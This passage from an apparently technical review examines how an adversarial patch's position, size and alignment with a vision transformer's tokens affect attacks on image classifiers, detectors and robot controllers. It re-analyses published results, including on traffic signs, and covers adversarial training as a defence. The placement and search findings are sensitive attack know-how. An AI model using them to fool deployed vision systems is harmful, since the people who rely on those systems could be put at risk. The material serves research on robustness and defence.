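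The range depended strongly on the random transformations used to train the patch. Without any, a patch had almost no success away from the anchor view. Scaling it by 0.95 to 1.05, along with other mild changes, helped a little. The default setting, which combined scaling from 0.7 to 1.25 (equivalent to distances of 1.43 to 0.8 times the original) with stronger changes of other kinds, helped much more. Extending the scaling to 0.6 to 1.4 didn't consistently help further. Training with blur, noise and compression but no geometric changes left success near zero in most views, so a patch that tolerates lost detail also needs to tolerate changes in size and position.

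These patches were tailored to a single view of a single scene. When Yuan and Zhang moved them to other scenes with the same kind of object, the targeted success rate fell almost to its level without a patch. A universal patch might lose its effect more slowly as the camera moves.

### What a size curve has to state

A success rate "at 2% coverage" may come from a patch trained at that size, a larger patch that was shrunk, or a patch trained over a range of sizes. To interpret a curve of success rate against patch size, readers therefore need to know the size or range of sizes at which each patch was trained, as well as its size when tested. Both should be given in pixels, along with the size of the network's input, because cropping and enlarging an image can restore a patch's coverage without restoring its lost detail.

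A paper that plots success against patch size also has to name the resampling method and say whether the program resized the patch before pasting it or the whole picture afterwards. For a printed patch, it has to give the print size, the camera's distance and zoom, and any resizing between the camera and the network. Readers can then tell whether the curve shows how small an attacker can make a patch or how far away a finished one still works.

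## Does a patch work better on the object or away from it?

A universal patch usually works slightly better on the object than at a random position. In PatchMap, the largest experiment on this question, moving ready-made patches onto the object raised untargeted success by an average of 2 to 5 percentage points. The positions the attacker computed the patch for can affect success much more than whether it is on the object.

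### Hiding evidence and adding it

A patch on the object hides pixels that support the true class, such as a dog's face, and adds pixels that support another class. A patch beside the object only adds pixels that support another class, but this can be enough to fool the classifier, as LaVAN showed with patches in the corners of images.

The averaging model from earlier gives an idea of what hiding is worth. Suppose again that a network averages 49 cells, but now only the 16 cells on the object favour the true class, each by m, and the background favours neither class. A patch over n cells favours the target by g in each of them, so it wins when

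off the object: n·g > 16m

on the object: n·g > (16 − n)·m

A patch that covers two cells, or 4.1% of the picture, works only if g exceeds 8m when the patch is off the object, or 7m when it is on it. Placing the patch on the object hides evidence, but this reduces the required strength by only an eighth.

The saving is larger if the evidence is concentrated in a few cells. If the dog's face fills two cells and provides half of all the evidence, a patch on the face needs only 4m. A patch on two other cells of the dog still needs about 7.4m, only slightly less than a patch on the background. Which part of the object the patch covers can therefore matter more than whether it touches the object.

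The size of the object matters too. A 50×50 patch can completely hide a small bird, in which case a plain grey square of the same size would also cause an error. The same patch hides only a twentieth of an object that fills the frame.

### The PatchMap experiment

Kimhi and colleagues built PatchMap to study a patch's position separately from its pattern. They took the ten 50×50 patches that Pintor and colleagues had published and pasted them unrotated into ImageNet photographs. The patches had sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, and the positions formed a grid with two-pixel steps. At each position, they recorded ResNet-50's predicted class and confidence.

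The experiment was smaller than the preprint first suggests. Testing ten patches on all 50,000 validation images, as described, would take about 19 billion placements, but the preprint reports only 110 million. Kimhi and colleagues say they left out positions where the patch would overhang the frame, but even for the largest patch those are only 38% of the grid, too few to explain the difference.

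The journal version, published in December 2025, repeats that description, but its table has different numbers. According to the table, Kimhi and colleagues tested two patches, "Plate" and "Electric guitar", on 2,000 images. That gives 150.5 million grid positions, of which about 118 million fit inside the frame, close to the number in the preprint. They tried all ten patches on only 50 images and kept the two that did best.

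These are the shares of correctly classified images in which at least one position caused an error.

| Patch (pixels) | Coverage | "Plate" | "Electric guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25×25 | 1.25% | 79% | 82% |
| 10×10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The two patches in the table are unusually strong, since the other eight scored 76% to 83% in the 50-image trial. The chosen two scored exactly 84% and 94% in that trial, the same as in the table. Either the larger experiment happened to reproduce both figures, or some of the table's numbers come from the trial, where the standard error would be about six points for "Plate".

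Kimhi and colleagues report no results for a control patch. This matters most for the smallest patch, which could cause an error at any of more than 11,000 positions in each image. A grey 10×10 square might also change a borderline prediction at one of those positions, for example by covering a bird's eye, so the 69% figure doesn't show how often the adversarial pattern was necessary.

### How much did on-object placement gain?

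Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation model to put a patch on the object without access to the attacked classifier. The model estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object rather than the background. They slid a patch-sized window across the picture and chose the position where these probabilities had the highest sum.

They compared this guided rule with random placement and with a fixed rule, which they describe as the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The table shows untargeted success for "Plate" at 5% coverage. The CLIP row comes from the journal version and the others from the preprint.

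| Model | Random | Fixed | On the object | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% | 6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 |
| CLIP | 44% | 43% | 47% | 3 |

Both versions of the paper report an average gain of 8 points over random placement on the four standard models. The average gain from the table is 6.5 points, or 6.0 with the journal version's slightly different EfficientNet values. The stated gain of 13 points over fixed placement matches the table.

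A reviewer for the journal asked for a summary of the average gains. Kimhi and colleagues added averages ranging from 2.4 to 5.8 points, but told the reviewer that these were consistent with a gain of 8 to 13 points. The averages below are recalculated from the journal's table and cover only the five models tested with every patch, which excludes EfficientNet.

| Patch | Coverage | Random | Fixed | On the object | Gain over random (points) |
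|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 5.0% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 5.2 |
| Electric guitar | 5.0% | 37.4% | 30.6% | 42.0% | 4.6 |
| Typewriter keyboard | 5.0% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 40.8% | 4.4 |
| Plate | 1.25% | 24.8% | 23.2% | 28.8% | 4.0 |
| Electric guitar | 1.25% | 24.6% | 21.6% | 27.8% | 3.2 |
| Typewriter keyboard | 1.25% | 23.8% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 2.4 |

The gain is small but appears for every patch and every model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 5% coverage, the "Plate" patch had its highest success rates against ResNet-18, perhaps because Pintor and colleagues had used that network to compute the patches. But at the same size, the other two patches had higher success rates against MobileNet-V2, which was not used to compute them, than against ResNet-18.

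For a 10×10 patch on ResNet-18, Kimhi and colleagues report success rates of 27% on the object, 18% at random positions and 14% at a fixed position. These rates are surprisingly high for a patch that covers 0.2% of the image. The 25×25 "Plate" patch has more than six times the area, but caused errors only 22% of the time at random positions. Something unrelated to the patch's area may be causing some of the errors, and a control patch could have revealed it.

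The confidence figures are also inconsistent. For the 50×50 "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, the largest drop in confidence over all positions averages 0.62, but the average drop is 0.63 for random placement and 0.69 on the object. The largest drop can't be smaller than the drop at a random position in the same image, so the two sets of figures must come from different images or different calculations.

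### Does the gain come from being on the object?

The patches themselves may work better near the centre of the image. Pintor and colleagues trained them at positions up to 68 pixels from the centre, but a 50×50 patch can move 87 pixels in each direction before it leaves the frame. Random placement therefore puts the patch outside its training range about 39% of the time. Placing the patch on the object does so less often, because most ImageNet photographs show the object near the centre.

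This difference alone could produce the whole gain on ResNet-50. If the patch caused errors on 46% of images inside its training range and 28% outside it, the average over random positions would be 39%. A patch placed on the object would cause errors on 46% of images if it always stayed inside the range, even if covering the object didn't help.

It is unknown whether success falls that much outside the training range. If the fixed rule's positions were near the centre, its weak results would count against this explanation, but Kimhi and colleagues don't give the offsets. They could test the explanation with their own maps by comparing positions on and off the object at the same distance from the centre.

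Results from the guided rule may also understate the benefit of covering the right part of the object. The rule relies on a segmentation model trained to recognize only 20 kinds of object, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In a photograph of a volcano, it may find no object and place the patch arbitrarily. Kimhi and colleagues acknowledge that in pictures with several objects, it may choose one that has little influence on the classifier.

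Even when the patch is on the right object, the rule doesn't distinguish between parts of that object, such as a dog's head and its back. In the example maps, most of the positions with the largest effect were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. On ResNet-50, the "Plate" patch succeeded on 39% of images at a random position, 46% on the object and 84% at the best position. If the three figures are comparable, placing the patch on the object achieved less than a sixth of the improvement over random placement that the best position did.

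Kimhi and colleagues also compared the segmentation model's confidence that a position was on an object with how much the classifier's confidence in the true class fell. The two rose together only where the segmentation confidence exceeded 0.2. They suggest that at lower values the patch acts as an additional object, so it doesn't matter whether it lies beside the real object or on an unimportant part of it. This fits the idea that a patch can work both by hiding the object and by adding something to the image, but they had no control patch and so could not measure the two effects separately.

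### Salient positions in the 2020 experiment

Fendley and colleagues expected a patch to work best where the classifier was most sensitive. They used gradients to find the most and least salient points in each picture, with salience measured by how much a change at that point would affect the confidence in the picture's own class. The most salient point is often on the object, but it doesn't have to be.

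They computed patches for ResNet-50 under three placement rules (most salient, random and least salient) and tested each patch under all three. Because success varied widely between target classes, they reported results separately for the 15 easiest, 15 middling and 15 hardest of their 100 targets. The table gives targeted success for the middling and hardest groups.

| Targets | Positions in training | Test: most salient | Test: random | Test: least salient |
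|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Middling | Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middling | Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Hardest | Most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Hardest | Random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Hardest | Least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

Fendley and colleagues concluded that salient positions gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant, and that placing the patch where it was during training mattered more. They recommended random positions for both training and testing because the attacker then doesn't need to calculate saliency and loses little effectiveness.

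The second conclusion is clearest for patches trained at the least salient points. When Fendley and colleagues moved these patches to the most salient points, the success rate fell from 88.5% to 72.9% for targets of medium difficulty and from 49.7% to 25.6% for the hardest targets. It fell even though the patches now covered the pixels that mattered most to the true class.

When training and test positions matched, patches at the least salient points did about as well as patches at the most salient ones. An attacker who computes a patch for the least salient points may therefore not need to cover the important pixels. One possible reason, which Fendley and colleagues did not test, is that the least salient points tend to have similar surroundings, such as plain areas near the frame, and the patch can adapt to them.

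The table gives less support to the conclusion that salient positions hardly help. For patches trained at random positions, testing them at the most salient positions instead of random ones raised success by 1.2 points for the easiest targets, 5.6 for those of medium difficulty and 7.8 for the hardest. The average gain is 4.8 points, almost the same as in PatchMap.

Fendley and colleagues don't say which statistical test they used. A two-sample test on their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the targets with middling success and 0.17 for each of the other groups. This check is rough because grouping targets by success narrows the spread within each group. If they pooled all the targets, the large differences between targets could easily have made a gain of five points undetectable. Comparing each target with itself would have been more sensitive.

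### Saliency-guided placement on traffic signs

*Seeing Isn't Believing* reports much larger differences between placement rules. Besides ImageNet, it tests three vision transformers that classify German traffic signs. The guided rule places the patch at the peak of a Grad-CAM map. Each cell gives the rate for any error, then the rate for the target class.

| Model | Coverage | Grad-CAM peak | Centre | Random |
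|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 2.0% | 89.5% / 80.1% | 41.5% / 29.0% | 1.3% / 1.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2.0% | 97.1% / 93.7% | 95.1% / 78.6% | 11.1% / 2.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.0% | 90.9% / 88.2% | 56.0% / 51.1% | 13.9% / 0.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.2% | 98.5% / 90.3% | 77.0% / 24.7% | 3.7% / 2.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.2% | 95.0% / 93.1% | 93.2% / 91.1% | 36.3% / 4.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 8.2% | 97.0% / 96.9% | 96.3% / 95.4% | 13.7% / 0% |

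The gap between guided and random placement is weak evidence about whether a patch should be on the object, because random placement is not off-object placement here. Each picture is a crop of a single sign with a margin of roughly 10% around it. A 32×32 patch is wider than that margin, so it overlaps the box around the sign wherever it lands.

The guided rule doesn't use the sign's location either. It uses a separate ResNet-50 to compute a Grad-CAM map for the target class, which the attacker chooses. The map's peak marks the region that most strongly supports that class in the ResNet-50, and this region could be anywhere in the picture.

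Training positions are a more likely explanation. The published training procedure pastes every patch at the Grad-CAM peak, so random placement at test time would put the patch in positions it wasn't trained for. The paper doesn't describe a separate training run for each placement rule. A randomly placed patch covering 8.2% of the picture had 0% targeted success, while patches of that size trained at random positions can exceed 90% on ImageNet, which also suggests a mismatch between training and test positions.

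The ImageNet results in the same paper don't show a consistent benefit from covering the object, which is usually in the centre of the picture. On ResNet-50, a 32×32 patch caused errors on 4.8% of pictures when placed in the centre and 5.0% when placed at random. On DenseNet-121, the error rate was 91.5% with central placement and 29.5% with random placement.

For a 64×64 patch on ViT-B/16, untargeted success is 79.9% in the centre and 87.9% at random positions in the main results, but 99.9% and 97.9% in a later test of the same method. Only the first digits differ, which suggests typing errors. Placement hardly matters for this model if the second set of figures is correct.

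### Why do the three studies disagree?

The success criterion explains little of the disagreement, although one might expect hiding the object to help more when any error counts, as in PatchMap, than when the attacker needs one particular class. On ResNet-50, the three PatchMap patches gained 4 to 7 points at 5% coverage, close to the 4.8-point average for Fendley and colleagues' targeted patches. In the traffic-sign experiment, guided placement far outperformed random placement by both criteria.

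The strength of a patch affects how many percentage points a better position can add to its success rate. A patch that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve, and a very weak one may still fail in a better position. Odds, the number of successes per failure, allow a fairer comparison. Salient positions multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.6 in the 2020 experiment, and on-object placement multiplied them by 1.1 to 1.3 on ResNet-50 in PatchMap. Both studies found a modest benefit, although the two papers describe it very differently.

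Training positions can account for the largest differences. Training patches at the least salient points reversed the benefit of salient positions, and training positions probably caused most of the gap on traffic signs. They could also explain some or all of PatchMap's gain. An experiment could separate these effects by training patches at random positions across the whole frame and testing them on and off the object at equal distances from the centre, alongside a grey control patch.

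### Detectors and robot controllers

A patch's distance from the object matters more for object detectors than for classifiers, because a classifier combines the whole picture into one answer, while a detector gives a separate answer for each location. A patch can still affect the detection of a distant object if the receptive field for that object's location includes the patch.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed this with YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a patch covering 5.8% of the picture in the top left corner and used only pictures where it touched no object of the attacked category. Patches computed for individual pictures cut the detector's average precision from 76.0 to 55.4. A white patch and a patch of random noise had no effect, so the adversarial pattern caused the loss. Shrinking the later filters to reduce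 the receptive fields stopped a universal corner patch from working, but it also cut precision on clean pictures from 76.9 to 59.6.

A patch's effect can fade with distance from the object, even within one picture. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, digitally moved a patch around an indoor scene and measured how confidently YOLOv3 detected a tennis racket. The patch lost its effect at about 400 pixels from the box around the racket. They measured that limit for one object in one scene, and attackers can design patches for longer distances. Mirsky (2021), in *IPatch*, computed patches that change how segmentation models label regions far from the patch.

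Robot controllers also react more strongly to a patch near the object they must handle. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five controllers in simulated scenes containing a 25-centimetre square patch. They had computed the patch using one controller, with the patch lying beneath an object in each task. The table shows results for one of their two patches, averaged over the five controllers.

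| Patch and position | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 96.5% |
| Random colours, beneath the object | 80.9% |
| Adversarial, lower right of the table | 85.4% |
| Adversarial, lower left of the table | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, centre of the table | 72.0% |
| Adversarial, beneath the object | 38.4% |

The patch lies under the object, so it hides no part of the object from the camera. A random-colour control square in the same position causes some failures, but the adversarial pattern causes many more. Liu and colleagues also trained the patch beneath objects, so this comparison can't distinguish the effect of being close to the object from the effect of being in the position used in training.

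Another of their tests provides some evidence that a patch works better close to the object. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues shifted the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second, a position they had not trained it for in those tasks. The robots completed only 10 of 300 attempts. They handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures, and videos showed that most failures occurred while they were handling the second.

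## Which positions in the frame are most vulnerable, and how much does searching for them gain?

Convolutional networks tend to be most vulnerable near the centre of the frame, even when the object is in a corner, while vision transformers are about equally vulnerable everywhere. An attacker who searches each picture for the best position can fool either kind of network almost every time with a patch covering 0.5% of the picture. Part of that gain comes from making many attempts, regardless of where the patch is placed.

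### Separating the centre from the object

Since most ImageNet objects are central, a higher success rate in the centre could come from the position itself or from hiding the object.

Gu and colleagues measured how often their image-specific 16×16 patches succeeded at each position on the token grid, counting any misclassification as a success. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the success rate was highest around the centre and fell towards the edges. On DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, it was similar at every position.

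They then selected pictures with the main object in a corner and attacked ResNet-18 again. Patches in the centre still succeeded much more often than patches in the corners. They tested DeiT-tiny on pictures with the object exactly in the centre, and patches succeeded at similar rates across the frame, so the vulnerable positions did not follow the object in either network.

The results appear as colour maps rather than tables, so the size of the difference is hard to state. The main success rates are averages over 19,600 pictures. If that means 100 pictures at each of the 196 positions, the rate at any one position is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show a broad central peak but not small differences between neighbouring positions.

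The corner pictures also don't rule out an effect of training. ResNet-18 was trained on photographs with central objects, which may have made it rely more on the centre. DeiT-tiny was trained on the same photographs with the same recipe and has no central peak, so centred photographs can't be enough by themselves to cause one. They could still affect a convolutional network differently.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) computed a 16×16 patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, first in the top left corner and then in the centre, using 250 white-box gradient steps. The patch lined up with the token grid in both positions. The success rates below are lower bounds calculated from the accuracies the paper reports.

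| Network | Coverage | Untargeted success, corner | Untargeted success, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.51% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| ViT-B | 0.51% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| DeiT-T | 0.51% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| DeiT-B | 0.51% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 input | 0.17% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 input | 0.17% | 49.1% | 48.4% |

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre raised success on ResNet-50 by 22 points but changed it by at most 5 points on the transformers. Success on DeiT-B fell, probably because the optimisation was imperfect. When Lovisotto and colleagues added a second objective, which draws the network's attention to the patch, success on DeiT-B was 84.0% in the corner and 85.7% in the centre.

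The patch's position can change which of two networks looks more robust. ResNet-50 looks more robust than the DeiT-B with the larger input when the patch is in the corner, but less robust when it is in the centre.

These were ordinary photographs, so the 22 points include any effect of covering the object. That effect is probably small for a patch of this size, and the corner-object pictures suggest that the centre matters even when the object is elsewhere. The LaVAN results on Inception v3, another convolutional network, are consistent with this. Patches with out-of-range values reached 90% confidence only about half as often in the bottom right corner as across the frame.

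### Why central pixels may have more influence

Gu and colleagues suggest that a pixel in the centre can affect more of a ResNet's units than a pixel in a corner. Suppose, for example, that a network takes a 7×7 picture, and that each layer replaces every value with a combination of the 3×3 block around it, treating everything outside the frame as zero. The table shows how many units one pixel can affect and by how many routes, where a route is a chain of connected units with one unit in each layer.

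| Layers | Units reached from the centre | Units reached from a corner | Routes from the centre | Routes from a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 81 | 25 |
| 3 | 49 | 16 | 729 | 169 |

After three layers, the central pixel affects the whole grid and the corner pixel affects a third of it. After six layers, the corner pixel also affects every unit, but it has fewer routes to them than the central pixel does, however many layers are added. A real ResNet is deep enough for a corner pixel to reach most of its final grid, so the number of routes is probably the better guide to a pixel's influence. In the averaging model described earlier, a corner patch would change the scores of fewer neighbouring cells and need a stronger pattern to succeed.

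The count treats all routes as equally strong. Training strengthens some and weakens others, so the example can't predict how much a patch's success should differ between the centre and a corner.

Gu and colleagues conjecture that DeiT, a vision transformer, has no such edge effect because each token can exchange information with every other token in every layer, regardless of position. To test the explanation for ResNets, researchers could train one whose filters wrap around from one edge of the picture to the other. Every pixel would then have the same number of routes, and the central peak should disappear.

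### Choosing one position for each picture

An attacker can also choose a different position for each picture. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of choosing one 16×16 square on the token grid. The saliency rule takes the square with the largest average gradient. The attention rule, which works only for transformers, takes the token that receives the most total attention from all the others in the fifth layer. After choosing a square, they ran an untargeted white-box attack for 250 steps. The table shows the share of 2,500 ImageNet pictures that each network still classified correctly.

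| Network | Random square | Saliency rule | Attention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 12.7% | |
| ResNet-50 | 31.6% | 24.0% | |
| ResNet-152 | 32.1% | 22.6% | |
| DeiT-Ti | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| DeiT-S | 7.4% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| DeiT-B | 24.8% | 24.7% | 22.1% |

The better rule lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 8 to 9 points and the DeiT networks' by only 1 to 3. The two smaller DeiT networks had little accuracy left to lose, but DeiT-B started with accuracy close to ResNet-18's and lost only a third as much. This is consistent with the position maps, which show few weak spots for transformers.

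On DeiT-S, the saliency rule did worse than a random choice. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the clean image, which is evidently a poor predictor of where a strong patch will work on that network.

Position also matters less when the patch covers more area. With four squares instead of one, random selection left ResNet-50 with 0.6% accuracy and the saliency rule left it with 1.0%.

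### Lining a patch up with the tokens

A patch's position relative to a transformer's token grid can matter more than its position in the frame. One 16×16 patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of pictures when it filled a token exactly and on 47.9% at random offsets. A patch at a random offset overlaps up to four tokens and covers, on average, only 56% of the token it covers most. The rest of that token still shows the original picture, so it is harder for the attacker to make the token attract the network's attention.

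For the 47.9% figure, Gu and colleagues computed each patch for the offset at which they tested it. In another experiment, they moved finished patches along one axis. The table gives the share of pictures on which the moved patch caused an error.

| Shift | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| 1 pixel | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 16 pixels (one token) | 8.4% | 29.2% | 0.3% |
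| 32 pixels (two tokens) | 4.3% | 18.2% | 0.5% |

A one-pixel shift ruins an image-specific patch on a transformer, as it does on a convolutional network. A shift of exactly one token does less damage because the same pixels again fall within a single token. Even so, the patch lost more than five sixths of its success on DeiT-small after such a shift, although Gu and colleagues describe patches shifted this way as still highly effective. One likely reason for the loss is that a vision transformer adds position information to each token, so the same pixels produce a different token in a different position.

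Larger patches behave the same way. A 112×112 patch fooled DeiT-small on about 5% of images when shifted by four pixels and about 35% when shifted by one token.

An attacker with a printed patch can't control its alignment, so they have to train it for every possible alignment. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) did this with a generator network, pasting its output at a new random position at each training step. The table gives the targeted success of these universal patches at random positions. Swin, the third network, limits attention to local windows that shift between layers.

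| Patch (pixels) | Coverage | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Misalignment therefore doesn't protect a transformer from a large enough patch. A 48×48-pixel patch completely covers at least four tokens wherever it lands, so a shortage of whole tokens explains little of the low rates at that size. A more likely cause is that the grid can cut the pattern into 16×16 squares in 256 different ways, and a universal patch has to work with all of them.

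At 8.2% coverage, the Amsterdam notebook's patches, also at random positions, succeeded against ResNet-34 on at least 86% of pictures, compared with 69.6% in the ViT-B/16 experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different methods and target classes, but it suggests that DeiT's greater vulnerability to aligned, image-specific patches may not hold for universal patches at random positions.

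### Trying every position

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched the frame much more thoroughly, placing 16×16-pixel patches at 365 positions in each picture. At 196 of these, the patch filled one token. At the other 169, it was centered where four tokens meet and covered a quarter of each.

Their white-box attack took 20 gradient steps at every position, kept the 20% of positions with the highest loss, and took 480 more steps at each of those. The attack counted as a success if the patch caused an error at any position. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network still classified correctly. XCiT-S is a transformer that also contains convolutional layers.

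| Network | Aligned patches | Straddling patches | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XCiT-S | 6.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Under 2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained DeiT-S | 24.7% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| Adversarially trained XCiT-S | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 17.4% | 14.5% |

Croce and Hein conclude that attackers should prefer straddling positions against ordinary networks that divide the picture into tokens, but the evidence for this is thin. On XCiT-S the difference was 18 pictures out of 1,000, and on DeiT-S both kinds of patch fooled the network every time.

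The DeiT-S result is compatible with the advantage that Gu and colleagues found for aligned patches, because they averaged over positions, while Croce and Hein counted only the best one. Aligned patches did reach a much higher loss at typical positions on DeiT-S. Alignment can therefore change how many positions in a picture work without determining whether any of them does.

Results from untargeted, image-specific, white-box attacks on ResNet-50 with a 16×16 patch give an idea of how much searching for a position can gain.

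| Source | Position | Gradient steps per picture | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Top left corner | 250 | 49.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Random square | 250 | 31.6% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Centre | 250 | 31.1% |
| Fu and colleagues | Most salient square | 250 | 24.0% |
| Croce and Hein | Best of 365 | About 42,000 | 1.2% |

The full search did far better than any single choice of position, but took about 170 times as much computation. The papers also use different images, trained networks and objectives. A better optimiser can lower accuracy a lot without moving the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack in the top left corner left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy, and Croce and Hein reduced that to 0% in the same corner. Croce and Hein give no matching figure for ResNet-50, so it is unknown how much of its drop in accuracy comes from the patch's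 position.

Adversarial training also changed which positions were vulnerable. In Croce and Hein's example maps, the loss on adversarially trained networks was highest where the patch covered features typical of the class. Ordinary networks did not show this pattern. The finding that vulnerable positions don't follow the object may therefore hold only for networks with ordinary training.

### Moving the patch while computing it

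Computing a separate patch at every position is expensive. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, developed a cheaper search that changes the pattern and the position together. It starts with random pixels at a random position and repeats these steps:

1. Paste the patch into the picture and compute the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class little confidence.
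2. Change the patch's pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Try the patch two pixels further up, down, left and right, and compute the loss in each place.
4. Move the patch to the best of these places if the loss there is higher than before. Otherwise leave it where it is.

A faster version tries one random direction per round instead of four. Both versions can get stuck because they never accept a move that lowers the loss, even if a much better position lies beyond it, so Rao and colleagues repeated the attack from many starting points.

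They used 8×8 patches on 32×32 pictures, covering 6.25% of each picture, and kept the patch off the central 10×10 pixels so that it would not hide the essential features. This leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions. The patch can still cover part of the object, which in such a small picture often extends well beyond the central pixels.

The table shows the robust error of normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Without a patch, these networks misclassified 9.7% and 2.7% of the images, respectively.

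| Pictures | Fixed position | Random positions | Search, one direction | Search, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch is so large relative to the image that it works at any position, so searching for the best one gains nothing. On traffic signs, position appears to matter a great deal, since the error rises from 12.5% when the patch is fixed near the top left corner to 95.4% when it is placed at random positions.

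However, Rao and colleagues ran each attack 33 times on every picture and counted an error if any run succeeded. The random patch was therefore tried in up to 33 places per picture, while the fixed patch stayed in the same place for every run.

That difference alone could produce most of the jump. The fixed patch fooled the network on about 10% of the signs it had classified correctly. If every position had an independent 10% chance of working, the best of 33 would succeed on 97% of signs, slightly more than the random patch's 95.4%. Real positions are not independent, so the typical position was probably somewhat better than the fixed one. Still, 95.4% is close to the success rate at the best position for each sign, and the rate at a single random position could be far lower.

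The search then adds only 3.4 points to a rate already close to its maximum. Searching helps more when the attacker can make only a few attempts, as Rao and colleagues found on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist patches at random positions.

| Attack on the patch-trained network | Random positions | Search, one direction | Search, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attempts of 50 steps | 16.8% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
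| 33 attempts of 100 or 1,000 steps | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

The search added about 9 points with three attempts, but at most 2.4 with 33 longer attempts, because random starting points had already covered much of the frame.

Trying a new direction requires an extra run of the network, so a fair comparison should give the random patch more steps. Three attempts of 100 steps at random positions take about as much computation as the one-direction search with 50 steps, but they produced an error of 18.1%, compared with 26.3% for the search. Trying all four directions takes two and a half times as much computation as trying one, and it did no better with this number of steps.

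A smaller patch can also do better than a larger one if it has more possible positions. On traffic signs, an 11×11 patch did slightly worse than smaller ones, although it covers almost twice as many pixels as an 8×8 patch. Rao and colleagues suggest that it had too few positions to choose from. Because patches could not cover the centre, it had only 84, a quarter as many as the 8×8 patch.

### Training against searched positions

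Rao and colleagues also used their attack as a defence, by adding patches to half the pictures in each training batch. They trained networks with different ways of placing the patches, then attacked each network using the four-direction search with 33 attempts per picture. The table gives the robust error.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
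| Random colours, random positions | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random positions | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one-direction search | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, four-direction search | 45.1% | 10.6% |

Training a classifier on adversarial patches at a fixed position mainly protects it against patches at that position. On traffic signs, this training cut the error to 3.0% when the attacker used the same position, but the error still reached 93.9% when the attacker could search for a better one. Training on patches at random positions removed most of this weakness, and training on searched positions helped further. None of these methods noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images.

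To find the remaining weak spots, Rao and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times on the same picture and recorded where each patch ended up. On networks without adversarial training, a patch could cause an error in almost every permitted position. On adversarially trained networks, the successful patches clustered in a few places, and on the network trained with the four-direction search, none of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. Each attempt lasted only ten steps, so a longer attack might have found more weak spots.

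Part of the search's gain in the table may come from the extra computation it uses during training. When Rao and colleagues allowed every placement rule 50 runs of the network per training patch, training at random positions gave an error of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, and the four-direction search gave 56.5%. On traffic signs, the one-direction search was still the best, with an error of 10.4% compared with 20.0% for random positions. Whether a defender should spend computing time on finding better positions or better patterns therefore depends on the data.

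### How many positions work in one picture?

Searching for the best position gains little if the patch works almost anywhere in the frame. If it works in only a few positions, the best one far outperforms a random one, as it did in PatchMap.

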